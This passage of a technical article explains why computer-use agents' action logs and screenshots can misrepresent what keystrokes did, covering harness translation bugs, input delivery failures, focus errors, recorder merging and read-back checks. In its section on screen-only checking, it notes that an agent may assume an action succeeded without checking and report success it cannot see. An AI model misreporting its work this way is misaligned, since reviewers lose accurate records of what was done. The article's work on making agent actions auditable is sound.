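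Google's sample can also make it seem that there are more frames than there are. It captures the screen once, after the last action in a turn, and attaches that image to the result of every action in the turn. The log of a three-action turn then contains three copies of the same image, and a reviewer might take the first to show the screen after the first action. Comparing the files would show that they are identical, but three separate captures could also be identical if the keystrokes changed nothing visible.

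A developer can limit the model to one action per turn by setting `disable_parallel_tool_use` in Anthropic's interface. The agent then needs more turns, and each screenshot sent to the model uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for text and images. It is cheaper for the harness to capture a frame after every action, send the model only the last one and keep the others for reviewers.

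The harness should store these frames separately from the conversation. For long tasks, Anthropic suggests keeping the last three screenshots and removing older ones every 25 turns. For its newest models, it recommends clearing them on its servers instead. A developer who saved only the shortened conversation would still have all the keystroke requests but few of the frames.

### Entries that stand for several keystrokes

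Anthropic's `key` action takes a repeat count from 1 to 100, so four presses of Tab can be one entry that still gives the exact number of presses. An entry for `hold_key`, which holds a key down for up to 300 seconds, is less exact because the number of times a held arrow key moves the cursor depends on the computer's repeat rate. A line break in the text of a `type` call usually reaches the application as Enter, so a call that looks like ordinary typing may send a message or submit a form.

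Other actions combine several inputs. `type_text_at`, which Google documents for its older Gemini 2.5 model, clicks at a point and types there. By default, it also clears the field first (`clear_before_typing`) and presses Enter afterward (`press_enter`). So if a log entry contains only a position and the word "search", the action also included clearing the field and pressing Enter. In the Gemini 3 models, the `type` action has no option to clear the field and presses Enter only on request.

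WebArena, a 2023 test of web agents, used this convention before Gemini's tool did. Its typing action pressed Enter afterwards unless the model switched this off. If a form was submitted and such a log shows no Enter, the agent didn't necessarily click a button.

Even the documentation may not reveal what a particular harness pressed. Google's sample code handles both generations of models and departs from its own documentation in three ways:

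- If `press_enter` is missing, it doesn't press Enter, although the documented default for `type_text_at` is to press it.
- It ignores `clear_before_typing` and always tries to clear the field.
- It does the same for the newer `type` action, whose description is just "Types text."

The sample presses Meta+A and then Backspace to clear the field. On a Mac, Meta+A selects everything. Suppose a user asks the agent to add a sentence to the end of a report, and the model puts the cursor there and returns a `type` action with the sentence. The harness would select the whole report, delete it and type the sentence. The next frame would show an almost empty page, and the action-call log would contain only the sentence. On Windows or Linux, where the select-all shortcut is usually Ctrl+A, Backspace would probably delete one character, which is much easier to miss.

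In both cases, the harness's own command log would list Meta+A and Backspace, and the reviewer would know that they weren't in the model's output.

A script can produce far more keystrokes than any of these actions. OpenAI also describes harnesses in which the model writes short programs that control the browser or desktop. One such program might read 200 names from a web page and type each into a form. The log would contain the program but not the names, and the page might have changed by the time anyone reviewed the log. To capture the names, the harness would have to record each command as the program issued it.

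### Text without key events

Playwright has two main ways to put text into a field. `pressSequentially` sends a key-down and a key-up event for each character. `fill` sets the field's content directly and signals the change to the page without sending any key events. If the text is "1250", a page script that listens only for key events would record eight from `pressSequentially` and none from `fill`, though the next frame could look the same.

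`fill` replaces any text already in the field, whereas `pressSequentially` adds characters at the text cursor. If a field already contains "Q3" and the log records the text "report", a reader also needs to know which method was used to work out the result.

Some text produces no key events even when a harness imitates typing. Playwright's typing function directly inserts characters that aren't on a US keyboard, such as "é". If it typed "café", a key recorder inside the page would log only the first three letters.

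When an agent pastes text, the log contains Ctrl+V but not the text itself, so the reviewer has to read it in the next frame, or find the earlier copy command and the frame that shows what the agent had selected.

A harness that logs text entry should record how the text was entered as well as the text itself, except for any secrets it redacts. A page-level recorder can add the field's content afterwards, however it was entered, unless the field is masked.

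### How recorders turn a person's keystrokes into actions

Researchers who record people to train agents log far more events than they need. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026), which describes an agent that learns from demonstrations, calls its raw log "noisy, redundant, and unstructured" and cleans it in a later step. Any cleaning rule discards something, so keeping the raw log helps reviewers.

The OpenCUA recordings that Lu and colleagues used come from a recorder called AgentNet Tool. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, say that a typical task can produce thousands of low-level events, which the tool reduces to an average of 18.6 steps. The reduction works roughly as follows:

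1. The tool captures each mouse and keyboard event, along with a video of the screen.
2. It merges consecutive key presses into a single `write` action that contains the text.
3. It joins modifier keys with the key they accompany, so Ctrl and C become one `hotkey` action.
4. It keeps only the start and end of each mouse movement, and combines steps such as the two halves of a double-click.

Keyboard actions make up about 15% to 17% of the resulting steps, depending on the operating system.

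Merging keystrokes loses the time between them, which could help distinguish a person from a program. It may also lose corrections, depending on how the recorder treats Backspace. If someone types "1520" by mistake, presses Backspace three times and types "250", the merged entry may show only "1250".

| Rule for Backspace | Recorded actions |
|---|---|
| Record it as a separate key | Write "1520", press Backspace three times, write "250" |
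| Apply it to the stored text | Write "1250" |
| Ignore it | Write "1520250" |

The second rule is the most convenient for training, since few developers want an agent to learn typing mistakes, but it is a poor rule for review. If the deleted text was a customer's bank details, the log would omit information the reviewer needs. Pillai and colleagues avoid this by listing every key whenever the typing includes an editing key.

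The final text can also be impossible to work out from the keys. People who write Chinese or Japanese usually type sounds in Latin letters and then choose from a list of matching characters. A raw log contains the letters and the input that selected a character, but not the list.

*AppAgent-Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder that reads the text from the field instead. After the person chooses a character, the recorder waits 0.05 seconds, then spends up to 0.35 seconds checking the focused field for changes. It does this through the accessibility interface, which lets programs such as screen readers find out what is on the screen. If an application doesn't make its text available this way, the recorder falls back on the keys.

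Reading the field gives the right text but doesn't show how the person produced it. That requires a list of keys, which doesn't directly give the final text. A recorder can store both, and comparing them would reveal corrections.

### Which frame goes with which action

AgentNet Tool pairs each action with a frame from just before it. For a click, it uses a frame from before the pointer started moving, because a pointer already on a button would reveal where to click to a model in training. It also adds a frame after the last action.

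Pairing each action with the frame before it suits training, where a model has to choose an action from what was on the screen at the time. A reviewer usually wants the frame after a keystroke, and the closest one in such a dataset is the frame paired with the next action.

VideoCUA keeps the whole video at 30 frames a second, so a reviewer can choose. ServiceNow, the company that published it, provides a script that extracts a frame at the time of each logged action. For their tests, Nayak and colleagues chose a different frame, halfway between each action and the one before it:

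*t*(frame) = (*t*(previous action) + *t*(action)) / 2

If a person presses Ctrl+S at 10 seconds and clicks at 14, the frame for the click comes from 12 seconds. A "file saved" notice that disappeared after one second would be in the video but not in the selected frame.

Nayak and colleagues reasonably call their recordings a superset of the information that existing training formats need, but the recordings don't contain everything that determines whether a keystroke was right. The researchers left shortcuts and typed text out of their automatic scoring because correctness "depends on application state", and had people judge a sample instead. The judges accepted 138 of 204 predicted actions that had no screen position (67.6%).

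*Work2Skill* (2026) describes another system for recording demonstrations, which stores selected frames instead of continuous video. Its recorder can capture a frame after a recognized shortcut, but a pause in typing triggers a capture only if the person submits the text or has produced at least eight characters or input events. To avoid an extra capture, the recorder may reuse a frame up to 1.5 seconds old as the image from before a shortcut. That frame can predate the last few characters typed, so a reviewer comparing it with the next frame might attribute those characters to the shortcut. Recording each frame's actual capture time would prevent this mistake.

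### A spreadsheet edit in both records

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a price in a spreadsheet and save the file. The program shows no mark for unsaved changes. The model returns a batch of actions in Anthropic's format, and the harness adds each action's start time.

| Time | Action and result | Frame |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07.900 | `screenshot` | Cell C7 contains 1,520 and the total is 9,870 |
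| 14:02:12.104 | `left_click` at (412, 318): OK | None |
| 14:02:12.391 | `type` "1250": OK | None |
| 14:02:12.702 | `key` "Return": OK | None |
| 14:02:12.958 | `key` "ctrl+s": OK | None |
| 14:02:14.215 | `screenshot` | C7 contains 1,250, the total is 9,600 and C8 is selected |

An operating-system log of the same batch would typically contain 14 keyboard events: eight for the digits, two for Return and four for Ctrl+S. It would show more precisely when the agent pressed each key, but it wouldn't identify the cell either.

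| Fact | In the log? | In the frames? |
|---|---|---|
| The old price was 1,520 | No | Yes |
| The agent changed C7 | No, only the click's coordinates | Yes |
| The agent typed the new price | Yes | No, it could have pasted it |
| The total fell to 9,600 | No | Yes |
| The agent pressed Return | Yes | No, though the selection of C8 suggests it |
| The agent pressed Ctrl+S | Yes | No |
| The file on disk contains the new price | No | No |

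Only the log shows that the agent tried to save. It also shows that the agent typed 1250 somewhere near the middle of the screen, but a reviewer would need the frames to see whether that replaced a price, a quantity or a formula.

The harness captured both screenshots here, so they share a clock with the log. If a separate program also recorded video, the reviewer has to match the two clocks. Let *L* be the time of an action in the log, *V* the point in the video at which its result first appears, and *d* the log time at which the video began. A result can't appear before the action that caused it, so

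*d* ≥ *L* − *V*

Each visible action gives a lower limit on the video's start time, and the largest limit is the best estimate. Suppose the selection reaches C7 at 4.433 seconds into the video, the first digit appears at 4.667 and the selection moves to C8 at 5.033. The three limits are 7.671, 7.724 and 7.669 seconds after 14:02, so the video began at about 14:02:07.724.

The agent therefore pressed Ctrl+S about 5.23 seconds into the video, or slightly earlier, because the program took some time to draw the digit. At 30 frames a second, this is around frame 157. The reviewer can start there and look for a "saved" notice or an error message that disappeared before the harness captured its screenshot 1.3 seconds later.

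## Why a logged keystroke may not have had its effect

In the spreadsheet example, the harness could have returned "OK" for Ctrl+S even if the save had failed. A keystroke can fail because the harness translates the request incorrectly, the operating system or browser doesn't deliver the input events correctly, the wrong window or field receives them, or the application misinterprets them. The log entry often looks the same as one for a keystroke that worked.

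Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested translation and delivery directly in *cua-speedrun*, a benchmark of how quickly agents work. They built an application that records the keyboard and mouse input it receives, and compared its record with the input the harness was supposed to send. They ran 94 cases through SSH and PyAutoGUI, a Python library that many harnesses use to control the mouse and keyboard, and 11 (12%) failed. An agent's everyday failure rate is probably well below 12%, because the failures included rarely used keys such as Menu, but they also included "<", which agents need for code, formulas and terminal commands.

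### Translation by the harness

In Aggarwal and colleagues' work, the harness used PyAutoGUI to type "<", but the application received ">". PyAutoGUI holds down Shift for a list of characters that includes "<". This affects a lot of research, because *OSWorld* (2024), the original version of OSWorld-Verified, sends most of its actions through PyAutoGUI. People who run Agent-S, an open-source framework for computer-use agents, on OSWorld can work around the problem by deleting "<" from the list in the library's code inside the virtual machine. If this works, the key that PyAutoGUI presses must produce "<" by itself and ">" with Shift, unlike the comma key on a US keyboard. If the computer uses a US layout, a harness could instead send Shift and comma for every "<".

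Swapping "<" for ">" can destroy data in a terminal. `sort < names.txt` prints the names in order, but `sort > names.txt` empties the file, because the shell clears a file before redirecting output to it. A frame is the better record here because it shows the ">", while the action-call log would contain the harmless command.

Other layouts cause similar errors. On a Belgian keyboard, the double quote is on the 3 key and doesn't need Shift. Lightrun's *incorrect shift-key sequences in __init__.py* reports that PyAutoGUI holds Shift anyway, which types a 3 instead. Joshua_Allan_0's *Typing '<' in a different keyboard language with CV* describes an automation that typed "<578" correctly on the developer's computer in Britain but only "578" on a colleague's in Hungary. In a filter box, losing the "<" would change "less than 578" to "equal to 578".

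Shift can also affect neighbouring characters. In the Launchpad post *type() functions type incorrect characters*, a user had SikuliX, an older automation tool, type "/Users/abc/Desktop/a_b_c&D/File1" on a Mac and got "?Users/abc/DESKTOP/a_b_c&D?FILE!". The pattern suggests that Shift went down too early for one capital letter and stayed down too long after others. Changing the typing delay did not help.

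A harness may also lose characters that its input library can't type. Aggarwal and colleagues found that accented letters disappeared, so "José" would become "Jos", and that the keypad's Enter key produced no event. A reviewer can usually see a missing letter in ordinary text, but in a masked password field the only sign is one fewer dot, and a swapped "<" changes nothing visible. The login then fails even though the log contains the correct password.

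Shortcuts need their keys pressed together. Browserbase's *domain policies in stagehand* lists a fix that makes Stagehand, the company's library for browser agents, send key combinations "as a single chord". If a harness releases Ctrl before it presses A, an editor inserts the letter "a" instead of selecting everything, but the action-call log contains "ctrl+a" either way. Other failures produce an error. On Launchpad, another SikuliX user reports getting one when a script tried to press Ctrl+S while a Ukrainian keyboard layout, which has no Latin letters, was active.

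A harness can also ignore part of a request. *Fix Google CUA clear_before_typing behavior in Python client* (t-anjan, 2025) found that Stagehand's Python version ignored the `clear_before_typing` option of Google's `type_text_at` action, even when the model had explicitly set it to true. Stagehand clicked in the field and added the new text to the old. If the field contained "old@example.com" and the model asked for "new@example.com", the field could end up with "old@example.comnew@example.com". Stagehand's TypeScript version handled the option correctly, so the same call could leave different text depending on the installed version.

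The proposed fix, which was still open in June 2026, triple-clicks the field to select the old text before typing. This works for an email address, but in a multi-line box a triple-click typically selects only one paragraph. If the action has no coordinates, the fix presses Meta+A, then Ctrl+A, then Backspace, so that one of the two shortcuts works on any system. On a Mac, however, Ctrl+A normally moves the cursor to the start of the paragraph, so it could cancel the selection Meta+A had just made and still leave the old text in place.

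### Delivery by the operating system or browser

Many Windows programs send keystrokes with a function named `SendInput`. Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* says the function returns the number of events it inserted into the keyboard or mouse input stream. That number doesn't show where the events went. Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* says the function works at the bottom of the input system and has no information about what will happen to the input. Higher levels of Windows decide which window receives it.

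Windows may also block the input under a rule called UIPI, which lets a program send keystrokes only to programs at the same or a lower integrity level. A harness with ordinary rights therefore can't type into a program running as administrator. `SendInput` fails then, but Microsoft warns that neither its return value nor the system's error code indicates that UIPI was the cause.

In another case, described in Microsoft's *SendInput doesn't work but it doesn't return an error*, a customer's program tried to operate the Windows sign-in desktop. The function calls returned success, but Windows ignored the input because the program lacked a particular access right for that desktop. The same program had worked on the normal desktop, so a developer could easily have tested it there and trusted its log.

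Browser harnesses that use Playwright send keys to Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a debugging connection that delivers them to the web page and normally bypasses the browser's own shortcuts. When a person presses Ctrl+T, Chrome opens a tab without passing the keystroke to the page, but if a harness sends Ctrl+T through the protocol, the page's scripts receive it and no tab opens. A page-level log would therefore include the harness's failed shortcut but omit the person's successful one.

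A harness can open tabs and load addresses with the protocol's own commands instead of sending keystrokes. Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research, has a browser tool for page content and a desktop tool for the address bar, permission prompts and extension pop-ups, according to its computer-use documentation.

macOS normally turns Cmd+A into the editing command "select all", but a key event sent through the protocol can skip that conversion. The harness can name the command explicitly in one of the protocol's fields. If it leaves that field empty, the page receives the keys but selects nothing, and whatever the agent types next is added to the old text instead of replacing it. Angle (2022), in *WebDriver*, reported a related fault in WebKit, the engine behind Safari, where automated typing on macOS ignored a held Shift key. WebKit's developers fixed it in January 2023.

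The operating system can also intercept a shortcut, as macOS does with Cmd+Shift+4, which takes a screenshot. In *Web pages can't detect when CMD+SHIFT+4 has stolen keyboard events*, Mishiko (2023) pressed it in Safari on a page that displays key events, and the page still listed Shift and Cmd as held after both keys were up. A reader of such a log could mistake the next "s" for Cmd+Shift+S.

### Text that Kate never received

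Hermes controls the desktop through cua-driver, an open-source program that usually delivers input in the background, without moving the user's pointer or taking keyboard focus. On Linux with X11, the older of the two common display systems, it sends keys through XTest, an extension for simulated input, according to Hermes's overview of the feature. If background input has no effect, Hermes can repeat the action in the foreground, which briefly raises the window.

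In August 2026 this failed in Kate, KWrite and KDevelop, three programs for the KDE desktop that share a text component named KTextEditor. The component discarded simulated keystrokes entirely. Hermes's documentation describes the sequence:

1. The agent used a foreground `type` action.
2. The tool returned "ok" and the message "Typed N characters into the focused widget", where N stood for the length of the text. It marked the effect as "unverifiable".
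3. A fresh capture of the accessibility tree, the list of on-screen elements that screen readers use, showed that the text had never arrived.
4. Sending keys directly through XTest, without cua-driver, failed in the same way.

The same foreground method worked in Chrome and in KCalc, KDE's calculator. The documentation attributes the failure to the toolkit, not the driver. But KCalc uses the same general toolkit, Qt, so the problem seems more specific to KTextEditor. The account comes from one project and doesn't give the versions of Kate or KDE, so the fault may not affect every installation.

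The message was wrong. Its exact character count came from the text that the driver had sent, and would have been the same if the editor had inserted nothing. If the agent then pressed Ctrl+S, the editor would presumably discard that too, and the title bar would show no mark for unsaved changes because the document had none. With "Typed 240 characters" in the log and no unsaved mark in the frame, a careful reviewer could reasonably conclude that the agent had typed the text and saved it. The missing text would be obvious only if the frame included that part of the document.

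Under Hermes's instructions, the agent should stop after one loss of this kind and either write the file with its file tools and let the editor reload it, or control the program through another interface. This gets the text into the file, but the editor then displays words that nobody typed, and a reviewer has to check a different log to find their source.

The warning "unverifiable" was fairly new at the time. Cua's *Week of June 29, 2026* (2026) announced that the driver would report either verified success or an explicit unverified state for typing and several other actions, "instead of assumed success". A week earlier, *Week of June 22, 2026* (2026) had announced that actions in dead sessions "now fail loudly". Logs from older versions may therefore contain successes that were only assumed.

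### Keys that reach the wrong window or field

A correctly sent keystroke can still go to the wrong program. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which 78% of the tasks involve several applications, describes a failed change of focus that sent a paste back into the Excel sheet it came from. The log would still show the expected sequence of copy, switch program, paste. If the copied cells were still selected, the paste would replace them with themselves and the sheet would look unchanged, so a reviewer would see only that the text was missing from the other program. If the agent had since selected different cells, the paste would overwrite them.

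A field can also look ready for input when it isn't. In an example from *ComputerSD* (2026), which describes a way to train agents with feedback on each step, a user wants LibreOffice to save automatically every three minutes. The agent clicked a box containing the number 10, pressed Ctrl+A and typed "3". The box was greyed out because the checkbox beside it was off. The feedback was that neither keyboard action had any effect and that the agent should tick the checkbox first. A log of the agent's actions would contain a click, a shortcut and the right number, and only the 10 still in the box would show that the setting had not changed.

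Timing causes similar errors. Aggarwal and colleagues note that a typical harness takes two to three seconds from issuing an action to receiving the next screenshot, which incidentally gives the application time to respond. They built a faster version that takes 2 to 28 milliseconds. In one run with this version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra opened a Save As dialog, but the next screenshot didn't show it. The dialog appeared in the following screenshot, which the model requested 5.8 seconds later without acting in between.

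Astra waited, but a model can't check the screen between actions in a batch. A model might request Ctrl+Shift+S, the file name "report-final" and Enter in one batch. If the dialog opens late, the first letters of the name may go into the document, and the file might be saved as "rt-final". The log contains the full name, and the frame after the batch won't show the dialog, or the stray letters if the text cursor is off screen.

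With Hermes, the driver can type into a background window while the user works in another program, so a reviewer also can't assume that the window in front received the keys. A harness that sends input this way should log the target window.

### What the application does with the keys

Even when keystrokes reach the right field, the application may store something other than what was typed. Word processors correct "teh" to "the" and may turn "(c)" into a copyright sign. A spreadsheet often converts "3-4" into a date. Excel can also complete a cell from earlier entries in the same column, so if an agent types "North" below a cell containing "Northern region" and presses Enter, the new cell may also contain "Northern region". The screenshot then shows a plausible entry that doesn't match the five letters in the log.

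Many code editors accept the highlighted suggestion when the user presses Tab or Enter. An agent that presses Enter to start a new line may instead insert the rest of a function name and stay on the same line. Pressing Escape first usually closes the suggestion list, but in other programs Escape might cancel the edit.

Web pages can intervene at every character. Hyperping's *Filling Forms and Typing in Playwright* lists fields that fetch suggestions, inputs that reformat text as it arrives and editors that handle each key separately. It recommends simulated key presses for these fields, which rely on them, and Playwright's `fill` for everything else, which gives the page fewer chances to interfere. A reviewer can therefore trust the logged text more after `fill`, because the field normally contains that text unless the page changed it afterwards. With simulated typing, the page may also have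 changed the text as each key arrived.

If a Chinese input method is active when an agent types English, it treats the letters as the sounds of Chinese words. The English word "women" is also the usual spelling of 我们, "we", so an agent that types "women" and a space may get the two Chinese characters instead. If the text ends without a space or Enter, the letters may stay in the input method's pop-up and never reach the document. Li and colleagues found that a Chinese input method intercepted text from PyAutoGUI's `write` function.

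What a shortcut does depends on the software's settings and version. In *Suspected bug : obsidian not detecting input Cmd+, for settings hotkey*, a user of the note-taking program Obsidian reports that Cmd and comma stopped opening the settings after updates to the program and macOS. This is one person's report, and the cause is unclear. If the report is right, the same logged keystroke would have opened a window before the updates and done nothing after them. A harness that records the application's version makes such a change much easier to find.

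### The logged script and the stored script

Several faults can affect the same text. Suppose a script already sets `total` to zero, and a user asks an agent on Linux to add three lines. They should add up what customers owe and email the result if it is under 5,000. The action-call log contains this:

```python
for c in customers:
    total += c.owed
if total < 5000: email(total)
```

The harness uses an uncorrected copy of PyAutoGUI. The editor indents automatically: it starts each line with the indentation of the line above and adds four spaces after a colon. After the agent saves the file, it contains this:

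```python
for c in customers:
        total += c.owed
        if total > 5000: email(total)
```

PyAutoGUI turned the "<" into ">". The editor inserted four spaces at the start of the second line, and the agent's own four came after them. It then began the third line with eight spaces, although the agent had meant it to have none. (The editor probably also inserted a closing bracket after `email(`, but most editors let the typed bracket replace the automatic one, so this fault cancelled itself out.)

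Python uses indentation to decide which lines belong to a loop, so the third line now runs once for every customer. The stored script still runs without an error. If three customers owe 3,000, 4,000 and 2,000, the logged version sends nothing, because the total is 9,000. The stored version sends an email after the second customer, when the running total is 7,000, and another after the third.

Someone who knew the keyboard layout could work out the ">" from an operating-system log, but not the indentation, because the editor added those spaces without any keystrokes. A frame of the editor would show both, but a reviewer would miss them if they took the exact text from the log and used the frame only to confirm that the agent had typed something.

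### Effects with no matching log entry

Some changes come from keys that the model never requested, such as those typed by a person who shares the session. Hermes encourages this by letting its user type in one window while the agent works in another. If a sentence appears in a document but not in the harness's log, the user may have typed it.

A key held by the user can also combine with a keystroke sent by the harness. According to Microsoft's documentation, `SendInput` does not reset the keyboard, so keys that are already down may interfere with the input it sends. If the user is holding Ctrl when the harness types the "s" in "sales", the application may receive Ctrl+S. This could cause an unintended save, but the harness's log would contain only the word "sales", and the user would remember only holding Ctrl. Microsoft recommends checking the keyboard's state before sending input.

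`SendInput` keeps the events of one call together, so the user's keys can't fall between them. If a harness makes a separate call for each character, the user's keys can fall between the characters. Even a script that tries to block the user's keys may fail. A post on the forum for AutoHotkey, a Windows automation language, describes a script that types "n" repeatedly while the user holds "z". A "z" sometimes gets through because AutoHotkey briefly removes its keyboard filter each time it sends a key.

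Windows marks simulated keystrokes, so an operating-system recorder can often separate the agent's keystrokes from those of a person at the keyboard. The mark is less useful if the person connects through remote-control software, which may also simulate their keystrokes.

The harness may also press keys that are not in the agent's action calls. Google's sample, described earlier, presses Meta+A and Backspace before typing. In *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a security test for computer-use agents, a second language model translates an OpenAI model's action calls into PyAutoGUI code. This second model is instructed to add an Enter press whenever a command goes into a terminal. If the agent's action call contains only `rm -r reports`, a reviewer might think the agent typed the command but didn't run it. The generated code would show the Enter, so a harness of this kind should keep that code alongside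 the action calls.

Some keystrokes come before the agent's first action. One OSWorld task asks the agent to copy a screenshot to "where my cursor is located" in a document. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains that the setup program moves the cursor from the first line to the ninth by pressing the down arrow eight times. If LibreOffice Writer had not finished loading, the presses could fail to move the cursor. The agent might then insert the image at the first line, where the cursor was, and fail the task because of keystrokes that weren't in its own log. XLANG Lab lists such timing problems among the reasons for revising the benchmark.

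A program that checks the agent's work may also change the files. *OS-Omni* (2026), another benchmark, scores LibreOffice tasks from saved files, and its Windows scripts "force-save when necessary" before checking them. This is fair in a test of document editing, since an agent shouldn't fail for leaving correct work unsaved, but it means that a correct file doesn't show that the agent saved it. A reviewer who finds a file modified just after the agent's last action should check whether the evaluation script wrote it.

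The table lists the main cases by stage.

| Stage | Failure | Log entry | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | PyAutoGUI types ">" for "<" | "<" | ">" in the text, but nothing in a masked field |
| Translation | Stagehand ignores the option to clear a field | New text, with clearing set to true | Old and new text together |
| Delivery | Windows ignores input to the sign-in desktop | Successful return from `SendInput` | No change |
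| Delivery | Ctrl+T reaches the page but not the browser | Ctrl+T | No new tab |
| Delivery | Kate discards simulated keys | "Typed N characters into the focused widget" | No new text and no unsaved mark |
| Focus | A paste returns to the source sheet | Copy, switch, paste | Text missing from the other program |
| Focus | The agent types into a greyed-out box | Click, Ctrl+A, "3" | The box still contains 10 |
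| Interpretation | A Chinese input method converts English letters | "women" | Chinese characters or an open list |
| Interpretation | An editor adds its own indentation | Text with the intended spaces | Lines too far to the right, if in view |
| No matching entry | The user holds Ctrl while the agent types "s" | The letter "s" | A missing letter, and perhaps a save notice |
| No matching entry | The harness adds Enter to a command | The command without Enter | Output or a new prompt |
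| No matching entry | An evaluation script saves the file | Nothing | Usually none after the agent's last frame |

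## Checking the effect itself

When a log entry and the frames around it don't show whether a keystroke worked, a harness can do a read-back, which means querying the application, the accessibility tree or the file after the action.

### Verdicts from cua-driver

cua-driver, the program that carries out Hermes's desktop actions, returns a verdict with every input action. Hermes's documentation describes the cycle, which runs roughly as follows:

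1. The agent captures the target window and receives a screenshot and a numbered list of elements from the accessibility tree.
2. It requests an action, such as typing text into a field.
3. The driver delivers the input and, where it can, reads the result back from the tree.
4. The driver returns a field named `effect` with one of three values. Another field, `verified`, is true only if the driver read the result back.
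5. The agent chooses its next step according to `effect`.

| `effect` | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "confirmed" | The driver read the result back | Continue, and don't repeat the action |
| "unverifiable" | The driver delivered the input but didn't establish its effect | Capture the window again and look for the effect before any retry |
| "suspected_noop" | The action ran but almost certainly did nothing | Deliver the input another way, for instance in the foreground |

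The driver may recommend another delivery method even when the effect is "unverifiable". Hermes's instructions require the agent to check before switching, because the recommendation doesn't prove that the first attempt failed.

A retry can do damage if the first keystroke worked. Let *k*(*s*) be the state after a key acts on state *s*. Pressing the key again is harmless only if

*k*(*k*(*s*)) = *k*(*s*)

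Saving roughly meets this condition, but many other key commands don't.

| Key | First press | Second press |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl+S | Writes the file | Writes the same contents again |
| Ctrl+V | Inserts the copied text | Inserts it again |
| Ctrl+Z | Undoes the mistaken edit | Undoes an earlier edit that the agent meant to keep |
| Ctrl+B | Makes the selected text bold | Removes the bold |
| Delete | Removes the next character | Removes the one after it |

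Suppose an agent pastes a payment into a list, the new line lands below the visible rows, and the driver returns "unverifiable". If the agent presses Ctrl+V again without scrolling down to check, the list will contain the payment twice.

A new capture can show whether the input worked only if the effect would appear in the screenshot or the tree, and a silent save may appear in neither. The documentation doesn't explain how the driver chooses "suspected_noop", so an agent that receives this verdict after Ctrl+S should check the file before concluding that the save failed.

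Even "confirmed" covers only what the driver read. If the driver finds "1250" in a spreadsheet cell, the text reached the cell, but the file on disk may still contain the old price. The tree can also be wrong in some programs, and Hermes instructs the agent to compare it with the screenshot.

### When the agent looks only at the screen

Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes the outcome of an action without checking it. The company suggests prompting Claude to take a screenshot after each step, state what the screenshot shows and whether the step succeeded, and try again if it didn't.

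This catches a dialog that failed to open or text that went into the wrong field, but it doesn't help with a save that changes nothing on screen. Claude might report a success it can't see, or follow the prompt and try again. Saving twice does little harm, but the same instruction could lead Claude to paste twice.

If the editor marks unsaved changes, Claude can check the mark with the `zoom` action, which Anthropic recommends for small text such as tab titles and status bars. If a change leaves no visible sign, a developer has to give the agent another way to check. Anthropic's introductory example includes a shell tool alongside computer use, which would let Claude read the saved file directly.

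### The tree, the field, the file and the sent folder

The accessibility tree often contains details that a screenshot leaves out, such as which element has keyboard focus. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks agents' work. In an example from a shopping site, the agent's last screen showed cheap shoes, but according to the tree, the page was a keyword search instead of the category page, and some prices were above the limit. However, the tree describes only the interface, and an application that draws its own controls may supply little or no information to it.

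For text entry, the field's value is more direct evidence. It shows a lost character, an automatic correction or old text that the harness failed to clear. It can also show what an agent typed into a masked field on a web page. The harness can compare the value with the stored password and log only "match" or "no match", but it must do this before any tool replaces secrets with placeholders.

A correct value in a field doesn't show what the website stored after the agent submitted the form. Loading the page again usually does.

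To check a save, a harness can read the file's contents and its modification time, which the operating system updates when a program writes to the file. If the harness sent Ctrl+S at time *t* and read the file at time *r*, a save caused by that keystroke should have a modification time *m* such that

*t* ≤ *m* ≤ *r*

This is a weak test by itself. An automatic save or a sync program could also have written the file in that interval, and a file on a network drive may carry a timestamp from the server's clock. Older FAT-formatted drives record the time only to the nearest two seconds, so *m* can fall slightly before *t*.

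The contents are better evidence, particularly if the harness also read the file beforehand. If the file had the old price before Ctrl+S and has the new one afterwards, some program saved the edit. If the contents are unchanged but the modification time is new, a program rewrote the file without the edit. If the harness reads only the final contents, the price could already have been correct before Ctrl+S.

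The harness also has to find the right file. Sun and colleagues tested scripts that a language model wrote to check an agent's results, and found that some looked in the wrong place. Their own system first examines the application's folders and databases, then decides what to check. If a user asks for a saved note, for example, it finds where the application stores notes.

For email, the Sent folder can show details missing from the screen captures, including the final text and any Bcc recipients. If the message isn't there, it may still be in an outbox or within Gmail's cancellation period, so the harness should check again before the agent sends another copy. The mail service has normally accepted any message that appears in the folder, although a delivery failure notice could arrive minutes later.

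Online documents often keep a version history, which can show an edit that the agent later reversed. But programs tend to group several edits into one version and label it with the account name. If the agent works in the user's account, the history doesn't distinguish the agent's edits from the user's.

A check can change what a reviewer finds later. For example, opening an unread email usually marks it as read. Sun and colleagues' system reads the clipboard last because doing so disturbs the screen. It also permits only a fixed list of reading commands, and compares files before and after checking them to detect accidental changes.

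### Keystroke overlays

Programs such as KeyCastr on macOS and Screenkey on Linux display each keystroke on the screen as the user presses it, mostly for people who record tutorials. The labels resemble those that Gutwin and Greenberg added to their groupware. With such an overlay, a frame captured just after a save with no other visible effect might contain "Ctrl+S" in a corner.

The overlay shows the key but not its effect. The label "Ctrl+S" looks the same whether the save succeeded, failed, or happened in the wrong window. Labels also fade after a moment, so a harness that captures one frame at the end of a batch may record only the last label or none.

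How much a keystroke label can confirm depends on where the overlay program gets its input. An overlay that reads key events from the operating system may miss keys that Playwright sends straight to the browser. An overlay that the harness draws shows the keys the harness tried to send, so it repeats the harness's mistakes. An overlay can also reveal a password that the field would have masked.

Overlays are most useful when reviewers will have the video but not the log. If they have both, an overlay adds little beyond making the two easier to align, because it shows in the video when an otherwise invisible keypress happened.

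### Checks before the key is pressed

A read-back happens too late to prevent an account deletion or a message to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends that the agent pause for the user's confirmation before irreversible actions, such as sending messages, making purchases or modifying data.

Anthropic advises running this check before each action in a batch, which is important for email. Suppose a batch contains the text of an email and then Ctrl+Enter. If the harness asks for approval only before the whole batch, the user approves an email that isn't on the screen yet. Asking just before Ctrl+Enter lets the user read the draft in place and check the recipients.

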